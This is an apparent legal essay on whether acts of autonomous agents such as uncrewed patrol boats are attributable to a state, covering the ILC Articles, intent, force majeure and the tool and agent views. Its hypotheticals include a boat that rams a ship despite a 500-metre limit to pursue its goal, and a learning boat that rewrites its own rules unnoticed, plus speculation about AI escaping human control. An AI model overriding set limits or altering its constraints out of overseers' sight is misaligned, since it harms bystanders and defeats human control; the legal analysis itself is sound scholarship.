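# Whose Intent an Autonomous Agent's Act Expresses: State Attribution and Signals to Adversaries

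## Background: principals, autonomous agents and attribution

In international law, attribution means treating what a person or body did as the act of a state. A state can act only through people, such as soldiers, ministers and police officers, so rules are needed to determine which of their acts count as the state's. Drones, uncrewed boats and AI software complicate this because they can do things that nobody in the government ordered, or even things that the government had forbidden. The affected state must then decide whether the act was legally the other state's and whether anyone on the other side intended it.

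### Agents and principals

An autonomous agent is a machine or software system that chooses its own steps toward a goal without a human approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users often state the goal in ordinary language. Such instructions leave a lot for the software to fill in.

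In a military example, State A's navy sends an uncrewed patrol boat to shadow State B's ships at a distance of 500 metres. Officers set the task and the distance, and the boat's software picks the speed and course without anyone approving each turn. A boat that a sailor steers by radio is uncrewed but not autonomous. States already use uncrewed boats in combat. On 12 September 2026 a Ukrainian one sank a Russian one, which Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, reported as the first combat between two naval drones.

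The software example is probably more common. A company's security team assigns an AI agent to find out who has been probing the company's network. The agent decides which logs to read and which outside machines to query, and one of those machines may be in another country.

The principal is the state, company or person on whose behalf the agent operates, which is State A in the first example and the company in the second. The word comes from the law of agency, the part of private law about people who act for other people, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the entity for whom the agent acts. The term fits machines only loosely. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the legal relationship starts when the agent consents to work under the principal's control, which software does not do. A human agent's authority covers what the principal spelled out and whatever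 the agent "reasonably understands" to follow from it, so a court can decide whether an unlisted act was still part of the job. It is much less clear what a court could examine in the case of software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the question of what an AI agent "believes" as hard and controversial, and notes that agency law and the related economic theory developed around human beings. "Principal" is therefore best taken as only a label for whose job the machine is doing, without implying that the boat has duties or a legal standing of its own.

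### Three senses of attribution

Suppose the patrol boat rams one of B's ships. If B's government announces that it attributes the ramming to A, it could mean any of three things, which the Government of the Netherlands' *International law in cyberspace* distinguishes. Technical attribution is a factual investigation into who may have done it and how sure the investigators are. Political attribution is a policy decision to name a culprit, publicly or not, without necessarily attaching legal consequences. Legal attribution ties an act to a particular state to hold that state responsible for violating an obligation. Canada makes the same distinctions in a statement that the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, reproduces in its collection of national positions. Governments developed these terms for hacking, where origins are hard to trace, but the definitions don't depend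 on computers being involved.

Technical attribution at sea depends on questions such as who built the boat, where it entered the water and who was sending it commands, and these can stay unanswered for a long time. In November 2026 Ukraine used drone boats against Russian ships in and near Benghazi, Libya. According to Altman (2026), in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, the boats supposedly came from a mothership, while Russia and officials of the Libyan National Army, which is based in eastern Libya, maintain that they were launched from Albania. Albania denies this, but the dispute over the launch site could still draw it into the affair.

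AI can both help and hinder technical attribution. It may help investigators match patterns that people would miss, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several ways it could hide an attacker's identity: human perpetrators leave fewer clues when software does more of the work, attackers who use the same tools look alike, and an AI can write code in the style of another hacking group. Motives and money trails would remain as evidence, as would the servers that send commands, provided the agents still take commands. If the patrol boat needs no instructions after it leaves harbour, B has no command link to trace.

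Even a complete technical finding can leave out the important part, which is whether anyone commanded the act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI-run cyber operations, describes a framework with separate findings on which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. None of these findings entails another. B could prove that the boat belongs to A's navy, and even name the unit that switched it on, without learning whether anyone had commanded a ramming.

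Legal attribution is a different kind of step because it applies rules to the facts. Under the Dutch definition, it is a decision by the victim state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) instead describes it as a process governed by the law of state responsibility. The difference matters when the victim is wrong, because B can declare that the ramming was A's act and a court can later hold that it was not. The Dutch government's view is that B need not publish its evidence when it makes the declaration. B may still have to produce evidence if the dispute reaches the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

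How B may respond depends on whether it attributes the act to A politically or legally. B may expel A's diplomats whenever it likes, since that is unfriendly but lawful. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break one of B's own obligations to A, such as suspending a trade agreement, and the law permits it only in response to an earlier violation by A. Chen and colleagues stress that political attribution alone cannot justify a countermeasure; the wrongful act must be legally attributable to A.

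### The ILC Articles

The rules for that come from the International Law Commission's Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, usually called the ILC Articles. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to write down and develop international law. According to the Commission's guide to its own work, it began this project in 1955 and had five successive special rapporteurs, the members who prepare the drafts. The first, F. V. García-Amador, concentrated on injuries to foreigners and their property. Under the second, Roberto Ago, the Commission decided in 1969 to leave aside the obligations states owe one another and write only the general rules on what follows when a state breaches them. James Crawford finished the text, and the Commission adopted it in August 2001.

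That December the General Assembly commended the Articles to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption" (quoted in Bodansky and Crook, *The ILC’s State Responsibility Articles*). The Articles are therefore not a treaty, and no state has ratified them. Their force comes from customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Many of the Articles restate such rules.

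How many of the Articles reflect custom is disputed. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025) said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that certain articles go beyond existing custom, but also described many of them as an authoritative guide that states rely on in attributing wrongful acts and responding to them. Chen and colleagues report wide agreement that the attribution rules in Articles 4 to 11 reflect custom, and they point to how often courts use the Articles as a whole. A UN compilation found 163 cases with 392 references between 2001 and January 2016, and the latest update, from April 2025, added 88 decisions. Whether cyber operations have special attribution rules remains contested, but the general rules that apply to boats are about as settled as any in unwritten international law.

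States still disagree about whether to turn the Articles into a treaty. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the late 2025 debate in the General Assembly's legal committee, describes both positions. Supporters of a convention want more legal certainty and a text that all states have helped write. Opponents fear that negotiators would reopen and unsettle rules that work. The committee again postponed the question, this time until 2028.

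For the patrol boat, the central provision is Article 2. An internationally wrongful act of a state exists when conduct, which may be an action or an omission, meets two conditions:

1. the conduct is attributable to the state under international law, and
2. it constitutes a breach of an international obligation of that state.

Both are necessary, and each can hold without the other. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) is firm that attribution, taken alone, implies nothing about legality. While A's navy boat keeps its 500 metres on the open sea, every hour of shadowing is attributable to A, and presumably lawful. The reverse case is a fishing skipper from A who rams B's ship in a temper. B has the same hole in the same hull, but the skipper's conduct is not A's, because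 the conduct of private persons is not as such attributable to their state. (A may still answer for a failure of its own, if it neglected to take reasonable steps against the danger.)

Damage is not a general requirement either. Depending on the obligation, a breach may require resulting harm or only a failure to do what a treaty prescribes.

That last point reflects the distinction between primary and secondary rules that the Commission settled on in 1969. International lawyers call the obligations themselves primary rules, such as the duties not to use force against another state, not to seize its embassy, and to carry out the treaties one has signed. The ILC Articles contain secondary rules, which apply to all of these obligations alike. They determine when conduct counts as the state's, when a breach has occurred and for how long, what excuses are available, and what the responsible state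 then owes, such as stopping the act and repairing the damage. Under Article 12, a state breaches an international obligation when its act "is not in conformity with what is required of it by that obligation" (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). The article doesn't specify what the obligation requires, so a lawyer has to find that in the primary rule.

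In the ramming case, the obligation might come from the UN Charter's ban on the use of force or from a treaty between A and B on how their ships behave near each other. If B had offered the ship as a target in a joint exercise, the collision would still be A's act, but B's consent would mean it was not wrongful. If the boat had a different operator, the attribution analysis would have to start over, but the treaty would stay the same. Because attribution and obligation are separate, states can argue about which rules should bind autonomous boats without rewriting the law on whose act a collision is. The separation also makes it harder to infer intentions from a legal finding, because any requirement of intent normally belongs to the primary rule that sets the obligation, and many primary rules have none.

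### The ramming: five explanations and four operators

The crew of B's ship saw the patrol boat hold its distance for hours, then turn in and strike their hull, and at least five explanations fit what they saw.

1. **It was ordered to ram.** Someone with authority over the boat wanted the collision, and the instruction to stay at 500 metres was either a cover or out of date.
2. **The risk was foreseen and accepted.** Nobody wanted a collision in particular. But trials had shown the boat cutting in too close in heavy seas, and the people in charge sent it anyway.
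3. **It misperceived or malfunctioned.** The software put B's ship several hundred metres from its true position, or the rudder jammed.
4. **It pursued its assigned goal by a forbidden means.** Sensors and rudder worked. The task was to stay with the ship, the ship began to pull away, and the planning software selected a collision that would slow it down, in spite of the 500-metre limit.
5. **An outsider took it over.** Someone else got into the control link or the software and steered the boat into the ship.

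Only the first explanation is a clear case of A intending the collision, provided the order came from A. The second is harder to classify because officers who knowingly risk a collision have not aimed to cause one, though B may not care much about the difference. If the first is true, A has a strong incentive to offer B one of the last three instead.

Whether an act counts as ordered or as a forbidden means also depends on how exact the order was. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper about civilians who deploy AI systems in wartime cyber operations, sorts such operations into five levels by how specifically a human stated the goal, and finds that existing monitoring tools do not log how specific the goal was. At sea, an order to "shadow at 500 metres" is precise enough that a ramming plainly violates it. If the order were instead to discourage B's ships from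 using a strait, a ramming would be one way of carrying it out, and A's officers would have a harder time denying that they meant something of the sort.

The boat's operator can vary too. In the simplest case it is A's navy. It could also be a contractor working for A under a service agreement, a militia that A supplies with boats and money, or a private firm on A's territory that bought the boat for its own purposes, such as guarding an offshore platform. The law that applies differs across the four, from the rule on state organs to the tests of state control and the duty to prevent harm by private parties. What "ordered" means also depends on the operator. If the firm's manager ordered the ramming, it was deliberate and the firm is the principal, but A may have had no part in it. If the militia runs the boat, A and B are likely to dispute whether the principal is A or the militia.

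B therefore has to decide whether the ramming is A's act and whether B can tell if A intended the ramming. The operator's identity matters mainly for the first question, and which of the five explanations is correct matters mainly for the second, though a takeover by an outsider could change the answer to both. A court might spend years on the first question, but B's government has to form some view on the second within hours, while its other ships are still at sea with A's boats 500 metres away.

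## When the law of state responsibility asks about intent

Suppose a treaty between A and B requires their ships to stay at least 500 metres apart. If A's patrol boat rams B's ship, A cannot defend itself by showing that nobody meant the boat to go so close. Under the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary to Article 2, unless the obligation itself contains a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Attribution makes the collision A's conduct without ascribing any state of mind to A. The Commission even preferred *fait* to *acte* in the French text, partly because *acte* seems to imply that the actor intended the legal consequences.

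The default is narrower than it looks, because the Commission also declined to adopt a presumption for or against fault. An obligation may therefore require intent even if its text doesn't mention it. Much of the argument over AI and the use of force is about whether an obligation of this kind requires intent.

### Obligations that may require intent

Genocide is a clear case in which a state's responsibility can depend on intent. Under the Genocide Convention, killings and certain other acts count as genocide only if the people who commit them intend to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. If a state's autonomous weapon killed thousands of members of one group because of a targeting error, the state would not have committed genocide, though it might have broken other laws. The Convention also requires states to prevent genocide, and a state can breach that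 duty without sharing the killers' intent. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had not itself committed genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it.

The law is less clear on attacks on civilians. The principle of distinction, a basic rule of the law of armed conflict, forbids making civilians the object of an attack, but lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks it by hitting them in error. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds modest support for an intent requirement. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but saw no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017, the UK High Court described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States officially take a similar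 view. Scholars who reject an intent requirement point out that the treaties mention wilfulness when listing the gravest breaches but not in the basic rule.

The question arises under both Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51, which preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so on that view B could have a good legal claim over the ramming and still have no right to respond with force.

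In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ came close to requiring intent for an armed attack. The United States had justified destroying Iranian platforms partly by citing a missile strike on a US-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The court said that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and that someone had programmed it to hit a target in the area. Lawyers still argue over whether the court was setting a legal condition or commenting on weak evidence. If it was setting a condition, a strike by a weapon that finds its own targets would seldom count as an armed attack on a particular state.

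### Buchan's case for responsibility without intent

Most writers on the subject think that the ban on force requires intention. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that it does not, and builds the argument around AI systems that use force nobody intended. He begins by separating three things that "intent" could mean, which come out as follows for the patrol boat:

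- **Specific intent:** A meant to hit the very ship that the boat hit.
- **Hostile intent:** A meant to use force against B, even if the boat struck the wrong one of B's ships.
- **General intent:** A meant to use force against somebody, so A is in breach even if it was aiming at a ship from State C.

Most writers who require intent require hostile intent. On their view, A intends a collision that is virtually certain to follow from its orders, even if the collision is not its aim.

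Some argue that force requires intent because the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a forerunner of the UN Charter, renounced war as an instrument of national policy, which suggests a purpose. Buchan replies that the Charter prohibits force, a wider category than war. Another argument is that force is a kind of unlawful intervention, which consists of coercion, and it is hard to see how anyone could coerce by accident. Buchan thinks the two rules have since diverged and that violence need not be coercive. A third argument is that threats require intent, so force must too, since Article 2(4) bans both. Buchan is not persuaded, because two prohibitions in the same sentence can have different conditions.

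The argument from state practice that a breach of the ban on force requires hostile intent is harder to dismiss. In May 1999 American forces relying on an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China protested that the United States had violated diplomatic law and Chinese sovereignty but did not expressly invoke the ban on force, and several writers infer that China saw hostile intent as necessary for a breach. Buchan cites the Security Council debate, where China condemned the bombing "[w]hether deliberate or not" and Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the Charter. He concedes that none of them named the ban, so the episode gives only weak support to either side.

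Buchan has better evidence in governments' recent statements on cyber operations. None of the statements he surveys makes intention or negligence a condition of a breach, and Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". The United States did list intent among the factors to weigh in 2012, but Buchan points out that a factor is not a precondition. Still, most of these governments simply don't mention intent, which is weaker evidence than a statement that intent doesn't matter.

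His other arguments concern consequences. If a warship's AI air defence mistook one state's aircraft for another's, or a defensive cyber tool malfunctioned and attacked foreign networks, an intent requirement could leave the victim without the protection of Article 2(4). Victims would also struggle to prove what a state had intended.

Buchan relies on causation to stop responsibility from spreading to every accident. A's conduct must be a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This is easy to show, because there would have been no collision without the deployment. A's conduct must also be the legal cause, which for Buchan depends on whether a reasonable state in A's position would have expected forcible effects in the ordinary course of events. Some courts ask instead whether the harm was "direct", but he thinks that test leaves out the indirect effects that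 software often has. He finds the rival test of "proximity" too vague.

Under Buchan's test, a state that sends a surveillance drone into a forecast storm is responsible for the damage when it crashes, but not if the forecast was good and the storm was unexpected. A hacker's intervention breaks the chain of causation only if the state had good reason to think the system secure. If an AI system developed an ability to attack that its developers never gave it, Buchan would hold the state responsible if it had deployed the system without reasonable confidence about what the system would do.

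A critic could object that this is negligence under another name. Buchan replies that a careful state can still be responsible for harm it should have foreseen. In his example, one state plants a virus in another's sealed-off nuclear facility, and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. The first state is responsible for the damage even if it took reasonable steps to contain the virus. In most of his AI examples, however, whether a state is responsible depends on how well it trained, tested and secured the system. B would therefore need much the same evidence as in a negligence claim, and A holds most of it. The test could also turn into strict liability, if the general knowledge that AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly makes every surprise foreseeable. Buchan argues more convincingly that the law should not require hostile intent than that states have already agreed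 it doesn't.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A has another possible defence if the software classified B's turning ship as an attacker. Under Article 21 of the ILC Articles, lawful self-defence precludes wrongfulness, but B did not attack. On a strict reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, the defence therefore fails. A more lenient reading excuses a state that honestly and reasonably believed it was under attack. The United States leaned towards this reading in 1988, after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter, and several other governments seemed to agree. Iran maintained that the shooting was deliberate, and that even a genuine misidentification would have been grossly negligent and just as unlawful. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has tentatively suggested a limited excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes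 made when there is no time to deliberate.

Software has no good or bad faith, so the boat's classification of the ship cannot be called "honest". The standard of care proposed for AI errors in self-defence therefore applies to what people did before the boat left harbour. It requires good faith and objective reasonableness, which would include training the system on enough good data, testing it in realistic conditions and reviewing whether the weapon can operate lawfully. A demanding version would also require the state to have very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and run it against an opposing autonomous system. If governments thought these requirements went beyond what is reasonable, they could adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that includes them. Either way, A would have to prove that it met the standard. There is very little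 state practice on any of this, so it is closer to a proposal than to settled law.

In wartime, whether a state has broken the law can depend on a single human check. Pacholska imagines villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes, towards a military base. They ignore the warnings, and the base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look, they wrongly confirm the danger, and the commander orders fire. Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that the state has broken no rule, provided that no further precaution was feasible. In the other version, the system fires without human confirmation, and the state is in breach because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target.

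In the first version, civilians die and no state is responsible. Pacholska attributes this gap to the law of armed conflict, since the result would be the same if the sentries alone had made the mistake. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes that mistakes in war, with or without AI, must always leave such gaps. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, likewise conclude that the law makes states as well as individuals responsible for preventing certain mistakes. Calling a strike a mistake is therefore not a complete defence for a government.

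### Could a malfunction be force majeure?

A mistaken state misjudges the facts and acts on them. Force majeure, under Article 23, covers a state that could not comply at all. It has three elements:

1. an irresistible force or an unforeseen event brought about the act,
2. the force or event was beyond the state's control, and
3. it made compliance materially impossible.

The standard example of force majeure is a military aircraft that bad weather drives across a border. A state cannot plead force majeure merely because an obligation has become more difficult or expensive to perform. The plea also fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, or if the state had assumed the risk.

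A state cannot excuse harm as an accident if its officials were negligent. In 1906, a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice near the Chinese harbour of Chefoo killed an officer on a passing American ship. The United States accepted that nobody had meant to hit him but obtained reparation, because the French officers in charge should have stopped the firing as the ship came into line.

Pacholska distinguishes a simple mechanical failure, which lawyers usually treat as force majeure, from a failure in design, for which the state may be responsible. A's jammed rudder could qualify as force majeure if the cause was a hidden flaw that proper maintenance would not have found, but not if the crew had reported a stiff rudder the week before. A navigation error that puts B's ship several hundred metres from its true position is less likely to qualify, because an event of an "easily foreseeable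 kind" does not count as unforeseen, and sensors at sea fail in familiar ways. If the rudder and sensors worked and the planning software selected a ramming course, it is hard to see how compliance was impossible, since A could have left the boat in harbour or fitted a device that physically kept it from closing in.

Two points favour A. A state's own contribution defeats the plea only if it is substantial, so an innocent choice that looks unwise only in hindsight does not defeat it. And a state assumes a risk only if it does so unequivocally towards the states to which it owes the obligation, so launching an unpredictable boat probably isn't enough by itself. But A has to prove the excuse, partly because it is often the only state that knows the relevant facts. It would probably have to disclose maintenance records and software logs that its navy would rather keep secret. Under Buchan's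 approach to the ban on force, by contrast, an unforeseeable fault means there was no breach to excuse, and B would normally have to prove that the collision was foreseeable.

### Whose mind counts

If an obligation requires intent, a human being must have that intent, because a state acts only through people. The Commission refers to the intention or knowledge of the "relevant State organs or agents", but doesn't specify which ones are relevant.

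When a rule requires intent, the commander is the natural person to look to. Pacholska treats the decision to deploy the weapon as the relevant conduct, and holds that a commander who cannot foresee that it will engage only lawful targets should not deploy it. This works well for duties of care but less well for intent, since an officer who orders a boat to shadow a ship intends only the shadowing. Pacholska also finds it unfair to discipline a commander when a complex system has passed its legal review and then fails in conditions like those of its tests. She suggests that states might one day treat fully autonomous weapons as their agents. The weapon's conduct would then be attributed to the state, but the machine would still have no intent to attribute.

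Another candidate is the designer, whom a court has already chosen in a private dispute. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades between computer programs. Quoine ran the exchange, and an oversight in updating its systems cut off the flow of outside prices. B2C2's trading program then fell back on a price that its programmer had set in advance, and sold ether at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not set the price to exploit somebody's error, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented on the ground that an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades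 would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method suited a program that did only what its programmer had written. The fallback price was in the code, and the programmer could explain in court why he had put it there. With a system that learns, engineers choose the training data and the goals, and there may be no line of code about ramming to explain. They might know that the boat cuts in too close in some fraction of trials, but knowing about a risk falls well short of deciding to ram. If the boat goes on learning at sea, even that knowledge goes out of date. And if the designer works for a private company, the designer's knowledge is not automatically A's.

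It's also possible that nobody had the necessary state of mind. A's engineers may have known that the boat sometimes blocks a ship that pulls away, while its officers knew that B's captain usually does pull away. Anyone who knew both facts could have predicted a collision, but neither group foresaw it. Since international law treats the state as a single legal person, a court might combine what the two groups knew and conclude that A should have foreseen the ramming. But it could not establish an intention to ram in the same way, because neither group had one.

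### The five explanations under these rules

The table assumes that A's navy operated the boat and that the treaty requires a distance of 500 metres.

| What happened | Treaty distance | Ban on force, if it requires hostile intent | Ban on force, on Buchan's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ordered the ramming | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A foresaw and accepted the risk | Breach | Breach only if a collision was virtually certain | Probably a breach, since trials had shown the danger |
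| The boat misperceived or malfunctioned | Breach, unless A proves force majeure | No breach | Depends on whether a reasonable state would have expected the fault |
| The boat chose a forbidden means | Breach, and force majeure is unlikely | No breach | Breach if A lacked good reason to trust the software |
| An outsider took over | Doubtful: perhaps not A's act, perhaps force majeure | No breach by A | Depends on whether A should have expected the takeover |

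Both columns on force also describe cases of serious damage. Buchan thinks Article 2(4) does not cover trivial harm, so scraping a hull might breach only the treaty.

If the boat chose a forbidden means, A's own 500-metre order is good evidence that the officers did not want a collision, which helps A wherever the law requires intent. But the order also shows that they had thought about the danger of getting too close, which makes it harder for A to call the collision unforeseeable.

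If an armed attack requires intent, an ordered ramming is the only clear case in which B could respond with force, and only if the damage were grave enough. B's captain has to decide without knowing which explanation of the collision is true. If B sinks the next patrol boat that turns towards its ships, and A later proves that the first collision was a rudder fault, B will have to plead an honest and reasonable mistake.

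## Organ, agent or tool

All the obligations depend on whether the collision was A's act, and some also depend on whether anyone in A meant it. Articles 4 and 5 of the ILC Articles usually settle whether an act is a state's, but their drafters had people in mind. A patrol boat that picks its own course is not a person, a public body or a company, so a lawyer who wants to call the ramming A's act must first identify whose conduct it was.

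### Organs and entities

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state. An organ is a person or body that forms part of the state, in any branch and at any rank, so the rule covers a president, a tax office, a town council and an ordinary sailor. Anyone who has that status under the state's own law is an organ. Under the Commission's commentary, a government can't avoid responsibility by leaving a body off its official list if the body in fact acts as an organ.

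Article 5 covers people and entities that are not organs of the state but to which its law has given some governmental authority. The commentary mentions private security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. The state answers for them only when they are using that authority. When a railway company with police powers detains a passenger, that is the state's act, but selling a ticket is not.

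A boat fits neither article. According to the commentary, "person or entity" means any natural or legal person, and an act of the state must involve something a human being or a group did or failed to do. If an officer ordered the ramming, it is easy to attribute to the state, since the officer's order is the navy's conduct. Attribution is harder if the planning software selected the collision, because the most natural description is then that the boat did it.

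### The tool view

The usual answer is that the boat is a tool, and that its users did whatever it did. After the Chefoo shooting of 1906, nobody had to ask whether the bullet was an organ of France. Applied to the ramming, the argument has five premises:

1. A state acts only through human beings.
2. What a tool does while people are using it is part of those people's conduct.
3. An autonomous boat is a tool of the people who send it out.
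4. The people who sent this boat out belong to A's navy, which is an organ of A.
5. The conduct of an organ is an act of the state.

It follows that the ramming is A's act. The points about human beings and organs come from the ILC Articles and their commentary, and the navy's role is a matter of fact. One can still dispute whether the boat is a tool and how much of a tool's behaviour should be attributed to its user.

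Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, takes the strongest position. She considers it "unquestionable", on a correct understanding of an act of state, that when a state's armed forces use a weapon with learning algorithms, what the weapon does is attributable to that state. Neither the programmer nor the user can fully predict how such a weapon will behave. It may strike something its operator never meant to hit, which the US Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement". Gaeta argues that the user still carries out the physical act, even if lack of intent would prevent a criminal court from convicting the user of a war crime.

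She also argues that denying this would make it almost impossible to establish that a state had violated the law on the conduct of hostilities. Suppose an army launches a hundred loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, and three of them hit a hospital because of a software fault. If the fault meant that those three strikes were not the army's conduct, the state could disown the strikes that most needed an explanation, and an army with less reliable weapons would have fewer acts to answer for.

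That is a powerful reason to want a rule of attribution, but it doesn't prove that the law already contains one. "Unquestionable" is also too strong a word. Pacholska cites two writers who think a fully autonomous machine's conduct is not the state's unless the state had direct and effective control over it.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also starts from people, arguing that technology remains a product of human choices. Rohit Gupta summarises Boutin's scheme in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024). The commander's decision to deploy a system makes the system's conduct attributable to the state if humans control it directly, if it works alone within a set mandate and humans can override it, or if it only assists a human decision.

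A human may contribute very little to a decision. Boutin notes that people who formally approve a program's recommendations often cannot meaningfully evaluate them and tend to accept them. If an officer in A's headquarters clicked to approve the ramming course two seconds after the software proposed it, the approval would still be the navy's conduct.

Boutin and Gaeta disagree about a fully autonomous system that goes beyond its mandate. On Gupta's account, Boutin finds the causal link between the deployment and the violation too tenuous to hold the state responsible for the violation. But she would hold a state responsible if, when it developed or bought a system, it failed to ensure that the system complied with the state's obligations. A might therefore have to answer for how it acquired the boat, even if not for the ramming.

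### A boat that rewrites its own rules

Suppose the patrol boat keeps learning at sea. It leaves harbour with a 500-metre limit and a program that rewards it for keeping B's ships in view. After three weeks it has learned that it loses sight of fewer ships when it gets in their way, and it has replaced the limit with a rule to block any ship that pulls away. Nobody in A's navy has approved or noticed the change. The boat then rams B's ship.

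Pacholska reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules beyond a framework set in advance, and wrote in 2022 that none existed. Such weapons are the hardest case for the tool view. If the boat is one of these, the officers are still an organ of A and the boat still has no legal status, but it is less obvious that the officers used the boat to ram the ship. A rifle sends its bullet where somebody points it, whereas the rule that led to this collision did not exist when the boat left harbour.

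Naval mines are a better comparison for autonomous agents than rifles, since nobody decides which ship will hit a mine. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for mines laid in Nicaraguan waters. The comparison is limited, however, because the court treated laying the mines as the wrongful act, and a mine explodes according to a fixed rule set by its makers.

A defender of the tool view could reply that the officers chose a boat able to rewrite its rules, when they could have locked the distance limit. The reply seems weaker if the manufacturer had assured them that the limit was fixed. But someone who fires a shell believing it is a dud has still fired it. The assurance bears on whether the officers were at fault, and attribution doesn't depend on fault.

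The defender could also fall back on a narrower claim, that A's act consists only of what its officers did themselves. They launched the boat and left it at sea for three weeks without checking what it had learned. Omissions count as conduct, so the failure to check is part of the act, and nothing the software does later changes what the officers did. Pacholska's focus on the commander's decision to deploy is roughly this argument.

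The smaller claim is safer, but B may get less from it. Under the 500-metre treaty, the officers' failure to keep the boat away is a breach, no matter who or what chose its course. A breach of the ban on force is harder to show. Launching a boat to shadow a ship is not in itself a use of force, so B would have to connect the launch to the collision.

Gupta thinks Boutin makes a "fundamental error" by relying on causation, because the Commission did not base attribution on factual causation. Pacholska likewise holds that nobody needs to prove a causal link. They are right about attribution. A soldier's act is the state's because the soldier belongs to the army, whether or not the army caused the act. But if A's only act was the launch, B still has to show causation as part of the obligation, which is where Buchan puts it. If the ramming itself was A's act, B doesn't have to show causation,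 at least for attribution.

For a boat that rewrites its rules, the claim about the launch is secure. The claim that the officers did the ramming is a sensible reading of the law, and probably the one a court would prefer, but the existing legal rules don't require it.

### Machines as state agents

Alternatively, Pacholska suggests that states treat fully autonomous weapons as their agents. An "agent" here is someone through whom a state acts, not merely a program that carries out tasks. The state would answer directly for the weapon's conduct, as it does for an organ's.

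The ILC Articles do not list agents, but the commentary often refers to "organs or agents" without defining "agents". Pacholska takes a definition from a 1949 ICJ opinion on whether the UN could claim compensation for injuries to people in its service. The court understood an agent very broadly, as any person whom a UN organ had charged with carrying out one of the UN's functions, or with helping to do so. The person did not have to be a paid official or a permanent employee. Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that rules out a machine, and suggests reading Article 4 as if it covered "organs or agents".

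This would resolve the case of the boat that rewrites its rules. Under Article 7, a sailor's act can be the state's even if he changes his mind at sea and disobeys orders, and the boat's act could be treated the same way. B would not have to find an officer who made a wrongful decision. The boat would not acquire rights or duties either, since Pacholska limits the idea to state responsibility and rejects any suggestion that machines could themselves be accountable.

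The main weakness of this route is that the court wrote "any person". Pacholska acknowledges that nobody has used it and that she is describing the law as it might become. Gupta objects that its supporters show only that nothing forbids it, when they need a positive basis in the law of responsibility. As Pacholska notes, international law has no general rule on state responsibility for objects, only special regimes for things such as spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, if a satellite falls on a house, the state that launched it must pay, and nobody has to decide whether the crash was that state's conduct. States could write a similar rule for autonomous boats. Pacholska says they might also borrow from the many national laws that make owners strictly liable for their animals.

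### Lee's doubt about the nature of AI

Jaemin Lee, whose argument Gupta reports and answers, thinks the matter will stay unsettled until lawyers decide what advanced AI is. A system might one day escape human control to the point that it had to count as a legal person. Holding its maker or owner responsible for acts they neither knew of nor controlled would then be problematic.

The best case for Lee is that the rules of attribution depend on what kind of thing acted. Firing a torpedo is an act of the person who fires it, but a hired captain's later acts are the captain's own and become the state's only through some further link, such as membership of the navy. If AI systems come to resemble captains more than torpedoes, the tool view is the wrong starting point. Lee also suggests a possible link: a system could count as an "organ" or "entity" if the state delegated authority to it. Article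 4 gives this some support because it refers to a state's own law, and A's parliament could pass a law that made the patrol software an officer of the coast guard.

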